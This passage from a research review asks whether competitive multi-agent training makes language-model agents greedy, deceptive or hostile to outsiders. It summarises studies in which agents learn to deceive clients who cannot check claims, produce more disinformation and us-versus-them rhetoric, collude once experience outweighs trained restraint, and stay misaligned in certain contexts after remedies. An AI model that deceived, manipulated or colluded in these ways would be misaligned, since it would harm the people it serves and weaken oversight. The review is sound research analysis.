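The drawback is that each strategy meets fewer opponents (20 instead of 39 in a tournament with 40 entrants), so its average payoff is a less reliable measure of its quality. Outsiders could also restore the incentive by combining the two rankings and celebrating the overall winner. Oesterheld suggests that organisers publish less detailed scores to prevent this.

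A developer could use the same arrangement to select agents during training, but it would not remove every reason to attack. In Gathering, knocking out a rival would get an agent more apples in either pool. The arrangement also depends on each match starting afresh. If an attack left an opponent in B weak in later matches, that opponent might be a poorer trading partner for the attacker's rivals in A, so the attack could again improve the attacker's rank.

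### What training finds

An incentive to do harm matters only if agents discover it. Piche and colleagues found that language models readily learn to be greedy, despite starting with cooperative habits. They trained several open models in three two-player social dilemmas, rewarding each agent for its own result. One was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the actions named A and B, so that the models would be less likely to recognise the game. In the other two, agents divided items they valued differently, with or without exchanging messages first. In all three, average rewards moved towards the level greedy players earn. The trained agents could also exploit the larger gpt-oss-120B, which was too cooperative.

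A different learning rule produced different behaviour with the same payoffs. Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment, which adds a term to each update of the agent's policy. The term favours actions that help the other player if the agent has recently done better than expected, and actions that hurt the other player if it has done worse. The resulting agents cooperated but punished greedy opponents. Training in a social dilemma therefore does not inevitably produce greed. However, Macé and colleagues see a risk of vengefulness in learned punishment, if agents continue to punish when it no longer deters anyone.

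More complicated behaviour is harder to learn. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained models in games where players have secret roles and try to identify or mislead each other. The model received a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 otherwise. In Werewolf, where hidden wolves try to eliminate the villagers, its average reward peaked at about 0.88 but ended at about 0.38. In Secret Hitler, where elections and policies give clearer evidence of which side each player is on, it ended at about 0.63.

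The models learned more reliably when the reward targeted one skill. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at identifying players' hidden teams in the game Avalon rose from about 55 to 78 per cent. A raid on another group also requires several agents to coordinate, and the independent learners in Hughes and colleagues' Gifting game failed to keep even a simple alliance. Training is therefore more likely to produce greed and solitary attacks than joint violence, unless designers reward the steps that lead to it.

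### A disposition or a useful tactic

Two experiments suggest that competition can change how language models behave towards people. In the first, reported in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), two models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social-media posts. Twenty simulated people compared pairs of messages, and the researchers trained each model on the winning ones. In one version of the training, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. The table shows the percentage of messages in which GPT-4o detected a problem before and after that version.

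| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Campaign disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Nine of the ten figures rose, most of them only slightly. The change in campaign rhetoric is the most relevant to group hostility. Before training, one statement praised the candidate as a defender of the Constitution. After training, it named an enemy, "the radical progressive left".

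This still falls well short of a wish to harm outsiders. The models attacked nobody, and they may have set "us" against "them" simply because such messages win votes. El and Zou tested the models on new products, candidates and news stories, but the tasks were the same as in training, so such messages could still succeed. They compared the trained models with untrained ones, but a comparison with a model trained for just as long on messages chosen for accuracy would have helped show how much of the change came from competing for approval.

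In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether a competitive strategy carries over to new situations. Two agents bid for a contract from a client who could not check their claims. After a session, an agent reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions. When those instructions did not mention deception, Qwen's win rate rose from 8 to 44 per cent, and the share of its turns containing deception rose from 52 to 68 per cent.

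The researchers then moved strategies from one bidding scenario to nine others. Qwen and Gemini won every time with strategies developed under guidance to deceive, while Qwen won 67 per cent of the time with one developed under guidance to be honest. But lying could help an agent win in every scenario, so a tactic that works against any client who can't check the facts would produce the same result. The models' weights also never changed, so deleting the new instructions would remove the strategy.

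Behaviour that looks stable may depend on a few words. According to *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), larger models always or nearly always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the options were called Cooperate and Defect, even when the payoffs changed. When the researchers called the options Circle and Square, all four models tested played a mixture of the two. A model that attacks a player described as an enemy could likewise be responding to that word. To show that the model has a hostile disposition, researchers would have to vary the wording as well as the game.

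### From rivals to groups

Group scoring gives agents a reason to notice who is on which side. In Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues' boat race, agents learned to choose partners by colour when colour predicted who would paddle. If colour had instead predicted which attacks would earn reward, they might have learned to choose victims by colour, but this is a conjecture.

The evidence about group preference gives reasons to doubt that competition trains a lasting wish to harm outsiders. Köster and colleagues' agents still gained by dealing with agents of the other colour, and an invented record reversed the favouritism of Chen's language models.

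In self-play, an agent that plays for red in one game and blue in the next has no reason to become hostile to either colour, but it could learn to attack whichever side is not its own. Unlike hostility to one colour, this rule would apply to any new pair of groups. A test that used only the original colours could miss it, because the agent would show no consistent hostility to either.

### After further training

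Whether a hostile disposition would last depends partly on how much early training affects the final result. Macé and colleagues consider two possibilities. The first is that an agent's early motives develop into its lasting goals. Preventing spite early could then help, but only if developers can predict which motives training will produce and what goals those motives will become. The second is that the order of training matters little, and the outcome depends on the final training objective and the kinds of solution neural networks tend to find. Later training could then replace earlier hostility, provided the new objective penalised it.

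Research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave more widely, offers mixed evidence on whether such effects last. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that after common remedies, a model may behave well in ordinary tests but still misbehave in particular contexts. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) finds that further training to correct such models changes how they describe themselves, and that these descriptions correlated strongly with how harmful the models' answers were. Neither result concerns hostility learned through competition.

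Social behaviour also differs greatly between models. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Rates changed unpredictably between versions. Leading models from Anthropic still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the final round of repeated games, when cooperation could bring no future benefit. The newest Google models cooperated until punishment became impossible and then always defected. Some models therefore keep cooperating after it stops benefiting them, but the study compares separate models and does not track whether a disposition in one model lasts through further training.

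Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, tracked trained habits more directly. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B to use a coding tool for difficult mathematics problems, then gave it a growing record of easy problems that it could solve more efficiently without the tool. After five rounds, its use of the tool on difficult problems fell from 57 to 17 per cent under one training method and from 59 to 29 per cent under another.

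In a second experiment, eight agents repeatedly chose whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20 per cent if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20 per cent if too few did. Agents that stayed out kept what they had. Colluding therefore raised an agent's expected capital if success was more likely than failure. Han and colleagues had trained some of the agents not to collude. When four colluders were enough, this training reduced the initial collusion rate from 77 per cent to 57 or 36 per cent, depending on the method. Collusion then increased as agents saw others succeed. When six or eight colluders were needed, early failures discouraged it.

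Here too, the agents learned from a record in the prompt, and their weights did not change. The results show that experience can override trained restraint, so it might also override trained hostility that no longer brings rewards. The results don't show agents turning against a victim, because agents that refused to collude lost nothing.

### What carries over to a new game

Cooperation can carry over from one game to another. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used the Red-Black Game, a Prisoner's Dilemma between two teams of five. Members of each team argue for black, which means cooperating with the rival team, or red, and then vote. Each team gains 3 points if both choose black and loses 3 if both choose red. If they differ, the team that chose red gains 6 and the other loses 6.

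The researchers had a stronger model, Kimi-K2, produce arguments for cooperation, discarded those based on retaliation, and trained Qwen3-14B on the rest. One trained agent among four ordinary teammates raised the team's cooperation rate from 25 to 62 per cent. When the trained agent could only announce its vote, the rate rose only to 38 per cent, so most of its influence came from its arguments.

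Hsing and colleagues then placed 100 copies of the trained model in a version of Sugarscape where agents must trade sugar and spice to survive and can break their promises. They compared these agents with 100 untrained ones and told both populations to be exploitative.

| | Trained agents | Untrained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters ending in a completed trade | 91.5% | 21.6% |
| Deaths from old age rather than starvation | 85% | 13% |

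The trained agents had never seen Sugarscape, yet they kept cooperating there even when instructed not to. Sugarscape is more than another version of the game they were trained on, although agents still face something like a Prisoner's Dilemma when they decide whether to honour a trade. Cooperation also rose in a game where players contributed to a common fund. But the agents had learned from examples of cooperative reasoning rather than from rewards in a competition, so these results are evidence about what can transfer, not about what competition teaches.

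Uncooperative behaviour can spread too. Hsing and colleagues trained another agent to argue for defection and placed it among ordinary Llama agents playing the Red-Black Game. Cooperation fell from 62 to 13 per cent. In their main results, they don't report testing whether this agent also behaved worse in Sugarscape. Even if it did, that would show that selfishness had transferred, rather than a wish to harm outsiders, because defection earns points and Sugarscape has no rival groups.

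The nearest evidence on zero-sum self-play comes from *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen3-4B against itself in noughts and crosses and in Kuhn Poker, a three-card game. It then tested the model in Mini Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players share one score and have to interpret each other's hints.

| Training games | Score in Mini Hanabi |
|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 50.5 |
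| Kuhn Poker | 45.0 |
| Both | 24.5 |
| Both, plus Mini Hanabi | 54.3 |

Agents trained on only one of the zero-sum games scored fairly close to the agent that had practised Mini Hanabi. If zero-sum games made agents generally hostile, these agents should have cooperated poorly. The agent trained on both competitive games did much worse, but Yuan and colleagues attribute this to a lack of cooperative skills. On reasoning problems that several agents solved together, the same agent averaged 80.3 per cent, slightly above the untrained model's 79.1 per cent.

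These tests measure skill. A player in Mini Hanabi can fail because it misunderstands a hint, and the game has no outsiders to harm. No published study appears to have tested whether agents become hostile to other groups after zero-sum self-play.

Researchers could test for a lasting wish to harm outsiders by training two populations in the same game, with visible groups and a way to attack. They would score one population on individual results and the other on the difference between group means. Both populations would then keep learning in an unfamiliar game where an attack lowers the attacker's reward and benefits nobody. The researchers would run this game once with the old group markings and once with new ones. If group scoring had created lasting hostility, the group-scored population would attack outsiders more often than it attacked insiders, and more often than the individually scored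 population did, long after it could have learned that attacking lowered its reward.
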